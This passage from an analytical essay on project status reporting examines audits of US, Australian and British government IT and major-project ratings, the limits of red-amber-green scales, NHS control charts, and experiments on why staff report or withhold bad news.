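An earlier audit reached a much more favorable result. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2013) compared the official ratings of 80 investments, ten at each of eight agencies, with the projects' own documents. It judged 53 ratings consistent with the documents, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (2014), a news story on the audit, all seven inconsistent ratings were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where none of the ten ratings was fully consistent. Two other agencies had fully consistent ratings for all ten of their investments.

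The official ratings agreed with GAO's view two thirds of the time in one audit and less than a quarter of the time in the next. The ratings probably did not get that much worse in two years. The audits covered partly different agencies, and the later one sampled only investments that were mostly development, which tend to be riskier. Most importantly, the earlier auditors asked whether a rating was defensible, while the later ones calculated their own colour rating and checked for an exact match. Any figure for how often official ratings are wrong therefore depends on how the auditors judged them.

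The 2013 audit also found that a troubled project could look healthy without anyone giving it a false rating. The Department of Justice downgraded a project in July 2012, but the change did not appear on the Dashboard until April 2013. The Social Security Administration reset its projects' planned costs and dates every year, so a project could fall behind and then start the next year officially on schedule. The agency later banned routine resets. The Department of Energy reclassified several supercomputers as facilities instead of IT, and the Department of Commerce did something similar with its satellite ground systems. Both changes took the systems off the Dashboard. Commerce defended its change and told GAO that its CIO still reviewed the satellite systems every month.

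### The Defense Department's missing reds

The clearest evidence of a motive comes from a third audit, GAO's *Information Technology Dashboard* (2012), which covered six agencies from June 2009 to March 2012. Over that period the Defense Department rated 85 percent of its investments as low or moderately low risk, 15 percent as medium and none as high. The National Science Foundation also reported no high-risk investments, but it had only a handful in total, while Defense was running dozens of large and difficult systems.

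GAO found that Defense was the only one of the six agencies that considered how likely a rating was to trigger an OMB review. According to the audit, quoted in Nextgov's *GAO raps Defense for transparency* (2012), the department "advised yellow and red ratings could lead to OMB review". Defense had placed three investments that GAO considered high risk in the two safest categories. David Powner, who directed GAO's work on IT management, told Nextgov that the department was well known to have high-risk projects and that the Dashboard should show them.

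Auditors rarely find that an organisation took the consequences of a red rating into account when rating its projects. A project manager who softens a report to avoid trouble seldom records the reason. In this case, a whole department considered what would happen to it if it reported red, and then reported no reds. But the audit doesn't show how many ratings this changed, and a few would probably have been green anyway.

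GAO also found that about 47 percent of the investments at the six agencies kept the same rating for the whole period, nearly three years. Some projects are that steady, but others may have kept their rating because nobody was looking at it. Where ratings did change, four of the six agencies, including Defense, moved more investments towards higher risk than towards lower risk. So the agencies did sometimes report worsening news, even if late.

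According to GAO, Defense changed its procedure in March 2014 so that its CIO would consider outside assessments such as GAO's own reports. A year later, Defense rated 5 of the 25 investments in GAO's sample red, but GAO still judged 19 of the 25 to be riskier than Defense did. Defense's guidance may explain part of this gap, because it describes all of the department's major investments as "inherently high risk" and rates them relative to that baseline. Green then means something like "no worse than usual for Defense". An official can apply that rule honestly and still mislead a member of Congress who compares two departments' ratings.

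### What has happened since

Official ratings became greener while GAO was criticising them. OMB reported that the share of investments across the government at the two safest levels rose from 69 percent in 2012 to 77 percent in January 2016, and presented this as an improvement in the health of federal IT. GAO's comparison of 95 investments used ratings from April 2015, near the end of that period, and disagreed with most of the green ratings it checked. The rise may therefore have come from better projects or from more generous ratings.

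A law that Congress passed in December 2014 may have made generous ratings more tempting. It requires OMB and the agency to jointly review any investment that stays at high risk for four quarters in a row. A commentary in the trade publication MeriTalk argued that a long red rating could also cost a project its development money, and that Congress had therefore created a "perverse incentive". The writer predicted that the inflation of ratings would continue, but offered no count to support this.

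After the 2016 audit, eight of the agencies told GAO that they had begun to include active risks in their ratings. The last of these, Health and Human Services, sent in its new guidance in October 2023. Meanwhile, OMB dropped its requirement for monthly updates. GAO found that in the year to April 2018, Defense had updated 21 of its 26 major investments in at least two different months and had not updated three at all.

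GAO appears not to have repeated its comparison since 2016. It reasonably accepted the agencies' new guidance as a sign that their ratings "should better reflect" the true risk, but this is weaker evidence than GAO would get by rating another 95 investments and counting how many of its ratings match the agencies'.

### Australia's independent and self-assessed ratings

Australia could provide a cleaner test, because outsiders rate most of its large government IT projects, while the agencies running the rest rate their own. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) publishes the ratings every year. In its *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing* (2026), each project has one of five levels of "delivery confidence", from Low to High.

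If teams rate their own projects too favorably, ratings should fall when outsiders take over the assessments. According to figures DTA published with the report, the share of projects with an independent rating rose from 80.3 percent in 2025 to 88.3 percent in 2026, while the self-assessed share fell from 18.3 to 11.7 percent. Over the same year, the share of projects rated Medium-High or High barely changed, from 60.7 to 60.0 percent.

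This is only weakly reassuring, because there were about 60 projects in each year and the number that rated themselves fell from 11 to 7. Even if all four of those self-ratings had been inflated, correcting them would have lowered the overall share by only about seven percentage points, and other changes could easily have hidden that. Ten continuing projects fell from the top two levels to Medium or lower, ten made the opposite move, and some projects closed while others joined. It would be better to compare the independent ratings with the self-assessed ones, but DTA's figures don't separate them. With seven self-assessed projects left, it would take several years of data to find anything but a very large difference.

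The improvement among the lowest-rated projects is just as hard to interpret. Two projects were rated Low in 2025. By 2026 one had risen to Medium-Low and the other to Medium-High, and no project was rated Low. DTA attributes such improvements to better planning and governance and to visible progress. That may be right, but the published ratings alone can't rule out more lenient assessment.

DTA also reports that all 18 projects that closed during the year were "successfully delivered". Two fifths of them had spent less than half their budget. The reasons DTA lists include savings on existing contracts, reductions in scope, and early work that found the proposed solution was not viable, which led the agency to close the project. Closing a project at that point may have been an excellent decision, but calling it "successfully delivered" overstates the result.

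## What does the red-amber-green scale do to a status report?

Even an honest manager has to reduce a whole project to one of three colours, which leaves out much of what they know. So the scale may account for part of the gap between a project's true state and what executives believe about it. The British government's major projects are a good place to look for this effect, because the government publishes its definitions of the colours and more than ten years of ratings.

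### What the British colours mean

The Government Major Projects Portfolio covers the state's largest and riskiest projects, including submarines, railways and tax software. Each project is rated for "delivery confidence", meaning how likely it is to meet its objectives on time and within cost. In its annual report for 2023–24, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority (2025), which NISTA has since replaced, defined the three current colours and two that it dropped in 2021.

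| Rating | Successful delivery appears | State of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Highly likely | No major issue seriously threatens delivery |
| Amber/green (until 2021) | Probable | Risks need constant attention |
| Amber | Feasible | Significant issues exist, but look resolvable without an overrun if managers act promptly |
| Amber/red (until 2021) | In doubt | Major risks or issues in several key areas need urgent action |
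| Red | Unachievable | Major issues do not look manageable or resolvable at this stage |

A red rating is a forecast of where a project will end up if its problems stay as they are. That is how the minister can write, in the foreword to the latest annual report, that red doesn't mean failure, even though the definition of red uses the word "unachievable". The official *Project Assurance Reviews Delivery Confidence Guide for Review Teams* tells reviewers to give a red rating to a project that will probably fail but that superhuman, unplanned efforts might save.

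Each project's senior responsible owner, the official accountable for it, submits a rating every quarter. The annual report uses the last one of the year, unless NISTA has supported or reviewed the project in the previous six months, in which case it uses NISTA's own rating. The published totals therefore mix owners' ratings with NISTA's. At the end of March 2026 the portfolio held 189 projects: 29 green, 109 amber, 34 red and 17 exempt from publication, which the rules allow for reasons such as national security.

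### The same ambers in two headlines

The government released these figures on 13 July 2026. Its press release, reposted by BEC Business Cluster as *Government major projects demonstrate strong foundations for delivery* (2026), said most projects were green or amber, "showing that delivery is on track". On the same day, the construction-data company BCIS drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* (2026). It counted 39 ambers and 10 reds, which together made up 72 percent of the 68 infrastructure and construction projects.

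Across the whole portfolio, 138 projects (73 percent) are green or amber, and 143 (76 percent) are amber or red. Both counts are correct, and both include the 109 amber projects, so whoever writes the headline can choose whether to group amber with green or with red.

Neither headline quite fits the official definition of amber. An amber project has significant issues, so "on track" is generous, but "require intervention" is a little harsh because the project's own managers could give it the attention it needs. Another copy of the release, HAE's *Government Major Projects Demonstrate Strong Foundations for Delivery* (2026), more carefully describes delivery as "likely or feasible" for most projects. Highways Magazine put a question mark after "Strong foundations".

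### From five colours to three

The move to three colours in 2021 sharpened the focus of reviews and made the riskiest projects easier to pick out, according to the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021 to 22* (2022). The number of projects rated red jumped, and the authority attributed this mostly to the new scale.

| End of March | Red | Amber/red | Amber | Amber/green | Green |
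|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 44 | 84 | 29 | 12 |
| 2022 | 27 | – | 170 | – | 24 |
| 2026 | 34 | – | 109 | – | 29 |

However, the number of projects officially rated in doubt or worse fell from 51 in 2021 (29 percent of all projects with a colour) to 27 in 2022 (12 percent). At least 19 of the 44 amber/red projects had become plain amber, which moved them from "in doubt" to "feasible". Some of them may really have improved, but one was the first phase of the high-speed railway HS2, which appeared to recover when it went from amber/red in 2021 to amber in 2022, and was then rated red, meaning unachievable, in 2023.

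In 2016 the head of the National Audit Office expressed concern, in *Delivering major projects in government*, that a third of the projects were red or amber-red. Nobody can repeat that count on the three-colour scale, because it has no amber-red rating.

The authority's own summary figure could not show the loss. It is the average of the project scores, which run from 1 for green to 5 for red, and it works out at about 3.03 in both years. A project that moves from amber/red to amber improves the average by as much as one that moves from amber/green to amber worsens it, so the two changes tend to cancel out.

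Entropy, a measure from information theory, does register it. It is roughly the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a project's colour. The formula adds up −*p* log₂ *p* for every colour, where *p* is the share of projects with that colour. Entropy fell from 1.9 for the 2021 ratings to 1.0 for the 2022 ratings, so readers learned about half as much from a rating as before. The portfolio also took in 76 new projects that year, which may explain some of the drop.

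### What an amber predicts

Without the two in-between colours, amber covers both projects that will probably be fine and projects that may be beyond saving. It doesn't predict whether a project will improve or get worse. Of the 183 projects rated amber in March 2023, 122 were still amber a year later, 13 had turned green, 10 had turned red, 37 had left the portfolio, and one was exempt.

That makes amber a comfortable choice for an owner who is unsure or would rather not say. Like the careful answers the art student heard about her paintings, it is easy to defend if challenged. The owner can say amber was right if the project recovers, or that they reported significant issues if it collapses.

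A project can also stay amber for years. The Universal Credit programme, which replaced several British welfare benefits with one, was amber in nine consecutive annual reports, from 2016 to 2024. By definition, an amber project has problems that managers can resolve if they act promptly. Readers can't tell from the colour whether the programme had different problems, each resolved in turn, or one problem that nobody fixed.

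The green ratings look better in the same comparison. Of the 26 projects rated green in March 2023, 8 were still green a year later, 4 had become amber and 14 had left. A watermelon project would be expected to turn red once its problems came to light, and none of these had. This is mildly reassuring, although the comparison covers only one year and more than half the projects had left by the end of it.

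### Close to the line

Some organisations define their colours by numerical ranges. In 2003 the British government set a target for the percentage of emergency patients that hospitals should deal with within four hours. Balestracci's *It's Time to Ignore the Traffic Lights* describes how a region was rated green above 90 percent, yellow from 85 to 90 and red below 85. A region that fell from 89.9 to 85.1 percent stayed yellow, while one that rose from 89.9 to 90.1 turned green.

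Near a cut-off, chance can decide the colour. Suppose a region's true performance stays at exactly 90 percent, the cut-off for green, and chance typically moves each week's figure by two points. The region will be green in about half the weeks and will change colour about every other week. Managers may then spend time explaining changes that are due only to chance. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, one interviewee complained that ordinary variation "does … send a red flag to the seniors", when staff had very little time to spare.

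People also behave differently near a cut-off. If a company calls a project red once it is 10 percent over budget, a manager whose forecast comes out at 10.5 percent has a good reason to recheck the assumptions, and may honestly get the forecast below 10. A manager at 9.5 percent has no such reason, so the reports would lean towards amber even if every recalculation were defensible.

The British scale has no numbers, so the line between amber and red depends on whether the problems look resolvable, and an optimistic owner can usually think of a way to resolve them. We don't know whether British owners favour amber in close cases, because the colours don't show how close a project was to the line. The US Defense Department has considered whether a yellow or red rating would trigger a White House review.

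### Many ratings into one

A project's colour also has to summarise several things. The handbook for British reviewers defines red, amber and green for each of nine areas: time, cost, benefits, aims and scope, governance, skills, key processes, dependencies on outsiders, and the organisation's readiness to use what the project delivers.

There is no good mechanical way to combine them. A project could be green on eight of the nine but depend on a new law that parliament is unlikely to pass. Averaging would make it green. Taking the worst of the nine would make it red, which seems right here, but that rule would rate too many projects red. If each of the nine had an independent 10 percent chance of being red, the rule would rate 61 percent of projects red.

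The handbook therefore tells reviewers that the overall rating "is not a calculation" and relies on their professional judgement. It also notes that a project can be excellent in many areas and still be in trouble because those areas are out of step with one another. This is reasonable advice, but reviewers don't have to record a colour for each of the nine areas. An executive who receives an amber may be unable to tell whether it means nine moderate concerns or one fatal problem offset by eight good scores.

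The same thing happens when someone adds up the colours across a portfolio, because each project counts once whatever its size. Between March 2024 and March 2025, the number of red projects in the British portfolio rose only from 27 to 31. But three of the most expensive projects had moved from amber to red, and Civil Service World's *Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2025) reported that the total cost of the red projects had risen by £101 billion, to £198 billion.

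### Three managers, one step each

None of the examples so far required anyone to shade the truth. When people do shade it, as the two managers above Scott Ambler's team did, a short scale makes this easier because red is only two steps from green.

Small acts of softening add up quickly. In an invented example, a red status passes through three managers, each of whom independently softens it by one step with probability 0.3 and otherwise passes it on unchanged. The executive sees red only if all three leave it alone, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent. The executive sees amber if exactly one of the three softens it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44 percent. In the remaining 22 percent of cases, at least two managers soften it and the executive sees green.

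| Managers in the chain | Arrives red | Arrives amber | Arrives green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 3 | 34% | 44% | 22% |
| 5 | 17% | 36% | 47% |

Each of these managers passes on a status unchanged 70 percent of the time, and none ever turns a red straight into a green. Even so, two thirds of reds are changed by the time they have passed through three managers. The result depends heavily on the assumed probability. If each manager softened only one status in ten, 73 percent of reds would arrive as red and only 3 percent as green.

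Amber reports also become less reliable. In a company with 500 green, 300 amber and 200 red projects, three such managers would deliver about 191 amber reports, of which 88, or 46 percent, would be about red projects.

On the old British scale of five colours, the same three managers could not have turned a red into a green, since that would take four steps. At worst the red would have arrived as amber/green, in about 3 percent of cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the longer scale, because managers might soften a report more often when each step is a smaller untruth. Real managers also don't act independently. One who knows that the boss hates reds may soften nearly all of them, and one who knows that the level below always softens may correct for it.

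### Hospital boards and their charts

The best evidence on how colours affect decisions comes from English hospitals. Their boards receive thick packs of figures on infections, waiting times and deaths, and for years most packs showed whether each figure had met its target, often in red, amber or green. The alternative is a control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s. It plots a measure over time, with a line at the average and limits above and below it. The distance from the line to each limit is usually 2.66 times the average month-to-month change. A stable process stays within the limits about 99.7 percent of the time, so a point outside them probably has a cause worth looking for.

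Few boards used to see such charts. For *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (2017), Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues collected one board pack from each of 30 randomly chosen hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Only 88 of the 589 quality and safety charts in the packs gave any indication of how much of the variation might be due to chance. In one pack, a chart of readmissions had a striking peak in December. When the chart was redrawn with control limits, the peak fell within the range of chance.

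From 2017 the National Health Service (NHS) offered boards a 90-minute training session called Making Data Count, which showed them their own figures first in colours and then as control charts. *National Health Service (NHS) trust boards adopt statistical process control reporting* (Riley, Burhouse and Nicholas, 2021) describes one trust where general surgery and rheumatology were both red for waiting times, with a downward arrow. A board that saw only this would have had no reason to treat them differently. The control charts showed that general surgery had been improving significantly while rheumatology was getting significantly worse.

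Before the training, 72 percent of the 61 boards' packs had five control charts or fewer. Six to twelve months later, 85 percent had at least six. Board members said they were shocked to find that some green measures were slipping, and that they had spent time worrying about reds that were only ordinary variation. One recalled that a red used to lead to a request for more data, which could take three months to come back and often revealed nothing new.

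These accounts come from only seven people on four boards. Riley led the training programme, one of her co-authors did the interviews, and nobody watched the boards make decisions. So there is good evidence that the packs changed, but much weaker evidence that the boards' decisions did.

A later randomised trial could not show that the training caused the change in the packs. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, assigned 16 trusts to immediate or delayed training, and one dropped out. The share of quality and safety charts that were control charts rose by 30 percentage points in the trained group and by 29 in the waiting group. With so few trusts, the estimate of the training's effect ranged from a large decrease to a large increase. The most likely explanation is that the waiting trusts were picking up the method anyway.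 By the end of 2023 the NHS had trained more than 169 trusts, and they publish their board packs for others to copy.

The trial did not measure what happened to patients. Schmidtke and colleagues cite two other randomised trials in which hospitals that used control charts had fewer infections or surgical complications. Those trials support control charts but don't show that colours had been doing harm.

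The health service still uses colour. Its new format condenses each control chart into two small icons. One shows whether the measure is getting better or worse, and the other shows whether it can be relied on to meet its target. Orange means bad news, blue means good news, and grey means no significant change or an unreliable record against the target. In the trial, the trained trusts' use of full control charts rose by only 6 points, and the icons accounted for most of their increase. Even boards that had learned to read the charts apparently wanted a page of coloured symbols. But the new symbols show a measure's direction separately from its level, while the old colours combined the two.

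Only part of this carries over to IT projects. A project team can put its defect counts or weekly spending on a control chart. But the project's overall status is a judgement about a one-time event, so there is no stable history from which to calculate limits. An arrow showing the direction of change would still be easy to add.

### What the colours are good for

Colours are quick to read, and a minister with 189 projects can't study a chart for each. They also allow comparisons that other figures don't. The portfolio contains prisons, submarines and benefit systems, and only one of its 38 military projects put a money value on its benefits. A shared definition of red at least lets officials ask which project needs help first. With finer scales, people can argue for a long time over whether a project is amber or amber/red.

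The best argument for the convention is that a red rating can bring help. After the change to three colours, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority began following every red review with a second review of the project's recovery plan. In the first year, 28 projects received red ratings. Nineteen had their second review within the year, and 17 of those improved to amber or green. For each of the other two, the authority brought the project's leaders together to decide what to do.

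That is an encouraging start, but the authority was grading the results of its own process, and a red project's rating cannot get worse. The annual ratings are less encouraging. Of the 23 projects rated red in March 2023, 9 were amber a year later, 12 were still red and 2 had left the portfolio.

This help depends on someone being willing to report red. A British project owner who does so can expect experts to arrive, and officials take care to describe red as normal for ambitious projects, but the owner can also expect the press to call the project "unachievable". NISTA now has an AI tool that flags projects at risk of turning red, which it considers especially useful for projects it isn't actively monitoring. But the tool relies on data from the departments, so a department that leaves a problem out of its returns may hide it from the tool as well.

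## What leads a project manager to report trouble or stay silent?

When programmers or testers find a fault that nobody above them knows about, they face a smaller version of a project owner's decision about whether to report red. In experiments on this choice, people read about a fictional project. Most of these experiments use a model of whistle-blowing that the management scholars Janelle Dozier and Marcia Miceli published in 1985.

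### Three judgements

Dozier and Miceli built on research by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley into why bystanders often do nothing in an emergency. A bystander may agree that someone should call an ambulance but assume that someone else will. In Dozier and Miceli's model, an employee who notices wrongdoing first judges whether anyone should report it, then whether they are responsible for doing so, and only then decides whether to report it.

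Researchers who study IT projects apply the model to any bad news, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose five people learn in a meeting that the new payroll system can't read the old records. A programmer expects to fix it by Friday and doesn't think it needs reporting. Three testers think the sponsor ought to know but assume that the project manager will tell him. The project manager accepts that telling him is her job, but she remembers what happened to the last person who brought him bad news. Nobody tells the sponsor, and a memo reminding everyone of their duty to report would probably persuade only the testers.

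According to the model, the more strongly people believe that someone ought to report the news, the more responsible they feel for reporting it, and that feeling of responsibility makes them more willing to do it. Circumstances such as the size of the harm or the boss's temper matter because they change one or more of these judgements.

### A lethal bug

Park's dissertation contains three tests of the model, which he and his co-authors later published as journal articles. In one test, he divided 155 students at an American university into four groups. Students in two of the groups imagined working for a company that made radiation machines for treating cancer. Its new software was due to go to thousands of hospitals the next week, and they had just discovered a bug that could give patients a lethal dose. They hadn't caused the bug and faced no personal liability, but their boss disliked hearing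 about bugs, and the company had fired people for reporting them. If they said nothing, nobody would ever find out that they had known.

One of these groups read that the bug would affect 99 percent of patients, and the other that it would affect one in a billion. The remaining two groups read a parallel story about investment software that could bankrupt its users, with the same two rates. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions covered whether somebody should tell the boss, whether the student had a personal duty to do so, and how likely the student was to go to the boss immediately. The average willingness to report was:

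| | Bug kills patients | Bug bankrupts clients |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent affected | 6.26 | 5.89 |
| One in a billion affected | 5.14 | 4.71 |

The number of victims changed willingness by about 1.1 points, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Whether the victims died or went bankrupt changed it by only about 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

The students' answers to the one-in-a-billion version are doubtful evidence of what they would do in a real job. If the machines treated ten million people, the expected number of deaths from the bug would be 0.01. Yet the students leaned towards reporting it, even though the company had fired people for doing so. Some of them may have had strong principles, but it is also easier to risk a hypothetical job than a real one.

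Park then measured how closely the judgements were linked. With the other factors in the model held constant, students who believed one standard deviation more strongly that someone should tell the boss felt .58 of a standard deviation more personal duty to do so. The same increase in their sense of duty went with .57 of a standard deviation more willingness to report. Students who thought the bug would do more harm were also more likely to think someone should report it (.38).

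The model explained 51 percent of the variation in willingness to report, which Park considers compelling. But much of this comes from comparing answers to similar questions. A student who agrees that telling the boss is a personal duty is unlikely to say on the same form that they would avoid it. The number of victims, which Park set, accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation.

Park also gave the students a morality test, which asked whether they agreed with twelve statements, such as that they would never cheat on their taxes. Those who scored higher were more willing to report the bug, although the simple correlation was a modest .24. One of the statements was about respecting authority, which could just as easily lead someone to stay silent if their boss doesn't want to hear about bugs.

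The students' talkativeness had no significant effect, so Park advises managers not to recruit talkative people in the hope of hearing more bad news. However, the coefficient for talkativeness was .15, the same as for the direct link between morality and willingness, which only just reached significance. It is safer to conclude that the experiment was too small to show whether talkativeness matters.

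### Blame and deadlines

The laboratory experiments on the mum effect did not show how much people hold back for fear of blame. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, tested this by making some participants responsible for the problem. According to the account in Park's dissertation, 159 students imagined finding major defects in one of a system's two modules. For some, the module was their own responsibility. For others, an outside supplier had written it under a contract that made the supplier responsible for any delay. All the students were told that they could lose their jobs if they turned out to be responsible for a delay. The system was due in either one month or twelve.

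The students were more willing to report the defects if they could show that someone else was at fault. This raised their willingness directly and also strengthened their belief that someone ought to report the defects. In total, willingness rose by about .26 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation in how easily students thought they could clear themselves. The total effect of urgency was smaller, at about .12. Urgency had no significant direct link with willingness and worked only through the students' beliefs that someone ought to report the defects and that it was their responsibility to do so.

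Fear of blame may not fully explain the supplier's effect, because the story also changed what the developer could do about the fault. A developer can start repairing their own module right away, but has to tell somebody to get a supplier's code fixed. The deadline's effect is similarly unclear. With twelve months to go, a sensible developer might spend a week on a repair before telling the boss, and one of the questions asked specifically about reporting the problem immediately. Some of the students who seemed less willing to report may just have been using good judgement.

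Park and colleagues suggest that managers could hear more bad news by emphasising how little time is left to correct defects. Park's dissertation is more cautious about how individuals respond to pressure. Some may search harder for a solution and delay reporting until they find one, while others may decide the situation is hopeless and report it sooner. Using outside suppliers may also make a company's own staff more candid, but only if the supplier can't hide the problem from them. Park also warns managers against focusing too heavily on who is to blame for a problem.

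*Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring, 2007) treated blame-shifting as a way of saving face and tested whether the opportunity to do it affected willingness to report bad news in the United States and South Korea. The effect was statistically significant for the Americans but not for the Koreans, and without that opportunity the two groups did not differ significantly. Being able to blame someone else may matter less in Korea, but the effect could also have been about the same size in both groups and reached significance in only one.

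### How the boss will react

In the dissertation's last experiment, Park and Keil tested what creates a climate of silence, the shared belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. They later published the experiment as *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*. The 250 student participants imagined working in Atlanta for a software company headquartered in Seattle. In the scenario, they found a small bug in a module written by a contractor in India, whom they could not contact. They would not see their project manager again until the next month's meeting.

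Park and Keil varied three things about the company:

- The manager either welcomed bad news and asked for criticism or rejected it and never asked.
- The company either shared decisions widely and had formal channels for feedback from below, or had neither.
- The top managers were either similar to the student in ethnicity, age and gender or different in all three.

The manager's behaviour had by far the strongest effect on the climate, with a coefficient of .48, compared with .18 for differences from the top managers and .14 for the company's structure. A worse climate made students much less willing to report the bug (–.56).

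Together, these links in the model imply that replacing a manager who rejects bad news with one who welcomes it would raise willingness to report by about .64 of a standard deviation. In the radiation and investment stories, changing the number of victims from practically nobody to nearly everybody raised it by about .74. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different stories, but it suggests that a manager's reaction to bad news matters almost as much as whether a bug will hurt nearly everyone who uses the product.

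The climate had much less effect on whether students thought someone ought to report the bug, explaining only 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Most students who expected a bad reaction still thought the boss should hear about it. If the same is true at work, a company with a climate of silence won't gain much by explaining to staff why reporting matters, because they already agree.

"Climate of silence" may be too strong a term for what Park and Keil measured. They asked each student whether speaking up about this bug would be worth the effort, whether it could be dangerous for their career, and whether management would react well. In a real climate of silence, colleagues share and reinforce such beliefs, often over years, and students reading a two-page story have no such colleagues. The experiment shows that people's expectations about how others will react affect what they say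 they would do, but it can't show how a whole department comes to share those expectations.

Keil, Smith and two colleagues had already tested the effects of organisational climate and information asymmetry in 2004. Information asymmetry here means how easily the person who knows the bad news can keep it secret. Their model, which included both factors, explained 38 percent of the variation in willingness to report bad news. Climate affected willingness by changing how responsible people felt. Park and Keil later tested whether climate also affected willingness directly, which the 2004 study had not done.

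In *Will They Report It?*, Sajeev and Crnković used one of the 2004 stories but questioned how the original study had measured willingness to report. Keil and his colleagues had asked whether people would tell their supervisor, then whether they would tell the supervisor's boss if the supervisor did nothing, and then whether they would go to a senior executive if that failed too. They averaged the three answers. Sajeev and Crnković thought going over a supervisor's head was a different kind of act from telling the supervisor, so they analysed the answers separately.

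The 37 participants were graduate students in Sweden and Croatia, about 70 percent of whom had work experience. They rated whether they would report on a scale from 1 (definitely would) to 7 (definitely would not). They averaged 2.0 for telling their supervisor and 3.9, almost "undecided", for telling someone above the supervisor.

In the scenario, the participant is about to leave for a better job overseas, and nobody will ever know they were aware of the problem. Participants therefore had little reason to fear for their careers, yet they still hesitated to go over their supervisor's head. The group was very small, but its hesitation would help explain why the CIO in Scott Ambler's story heard about the problems only when Ambler happened to run into her.

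Sajeev and Crnković also describe a 2003 experiment by Tan, Smith and others comparing people in the United States and Singapore. The Americans' decisions depended more on whether the organisation would reward or punish bad news, while the Singaporeans' depended more on whether they could keep it secret. In their own study, Sajeev and Crnković found no significant differences between students from Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Asia, but with 37 people they could have missed quite large ones.

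They saw their results as a reason to teach future engineers about their duty to report bad news, and Park suggests that managers offer training in business ethics. Neither suggestion has much evidence to support it. Sajeev and Crnković cite an experiment by Berry and Berenbach in which students' ethics did not differ significantly after an ethics course. Training may also target the wrong judgement, since most people in these experiments already thought that someone should tell the boss.

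Factors are hard to compare across experiments because each experiment uses a different story and sets its own conditions, some more extreme than others. In *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), Keil, Tiwana and two colleagues instead used a conjoint design, in which practising managers judged a series of cases that combined several factors in different ways. Researchers can use the pattern of answers to estimate how much weight people give each factor.

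The factors included trust in the supervisor, personal responsibility for reporting, whether reports were anonymous, how responsive management was, and whether the climate encouraged reporting. The theory behind the study is that people weigh the benefits of speaking up against the drawbacks. On this view, anonymity helps by making a report less risky, and responsive management helps by making the report more likely to achieve something. If so, an anonymous hotline makes reporting safer, but people have less reason to use it if the company ignores the messages.

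### Does feeling responsible make people report?

In all three experiments in Park's dissertation, students who felt more responsible were more willing to report, though the strength of the link varied.

| What the story varied | Students | Link from "someone should report this" to "it is my duty" | Link from "it is my duty" to willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and type of harm | 155 | .58 | .57 |
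| Whose fault it was, and time left | 159 | .61 | .49 |
| Manager and company | 250 | .50 | .29 |

The evidence looks less settled when other researchers' work is included. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes the earliest of these experiments on IT projects. The researchers varied how much damage the project's failure would do if the person stayed silent, and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. They asked separately about reporting inside the organisation and outside it. Their model explained about 24 percent of the variation in willingness to report.

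Fifteen years later, *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly, with none of the original researchers involved. It confirmed that people who think someone should report bad news also feel more responsible for reporting it, but only when the report stays inside the organisation. It did not find that seeing a project as riskier reliably made people more likely to think someone should report the bad news, or that wrongdoing significantly affected how responsible people felt.

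Petter and colleagues found that people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command. Smith and colleagues had found the opposite, and the model depends on their earlier result.

Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals, and the laws that followed them, may have made people more sensitive to wrongdoing since the original experiment. That could explain why the amount of wrongdoing in the story made no difference, since even a mild case might now put people on their guard. Greater sensitivity doesn't explain why a sense of responsibility would make anyone more reluctant to tell a superior. Perhaps these participants felt responsible for solving the problem and wanted to solve it before telling anyone.

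Smith and colleagues' finding that risk had no effect is easier to reconcile with Park's results. Park compared a bug that would kill nearly every patient with one that would almost certainly kill nobody, while Smith and colleagues' story concerned damage to the company's finances. People may respond to the size of the harm only when the difference is enormous.

The reversed link is more troubling. Four experiments, including the one from 2004, found that people who felt more responsible were more willing to report, and that is probably the usual pattern. But Keil co-wrote all four and the 2001 original, and Park's three took their questions about responsibility from that original, so together they provide weaker support than four independent experiments would. The only near-exact replication by other researchers found the opposite, so a company shouldn't assume that making people feel responsible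 for bad news will lead them to report more of it to their bosses.

In Park's data, a sense of duty also seems less important than the model implies. In the experiment with the outside supplier, the belief that someone should report the defects correlated at .61 with a sense of duty, which correlated at .50 with willingness to report. If the belief affected willingness only by creating a sense of duty, the belief and willingness should correlate at about .31 (.61 × .50), but they correlated at .66. The other two experiments show smaller gaps in the same direction. Apparently, many students who thought someone should tell the boss said they would do it themselves, without thinking much about whose job it was.

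### Saying and doing

All of these experiments measured what people said they would do. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) writes that papers on whistle-blowing routinely end by conceding that people may not act as they say they would.

People's moral intentions and actions seem to diverge. In studies with hypothetical cases, people who score higher on tests of moral reasoning tend to be more likely to say they would blow the whistle, much as Park found. But when Miceli, Dozier and Near ran a field experiment in 1991 that gave people a real decision, those with higher scores were less likely to report wrongdoing. One field experiment doesn't settle the matter, but it is a good reason not to hire people based on their answers to a morality test.

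It may matter less that many of the participants were students. Trottier and Gordon (2016) used students to repeat an experiment first run on senior managers involved in financial reporting. The students' answers differed significantly from the managers', but both groups' answers led to the same conclusion. Student experiments may therefore be fairly reliable for identifying which factors matter, but not for measuring how much they matter. Park's students had two and a half to four years of work experience on average, but they probably had no financial stake in how the imaginary boss reacted.

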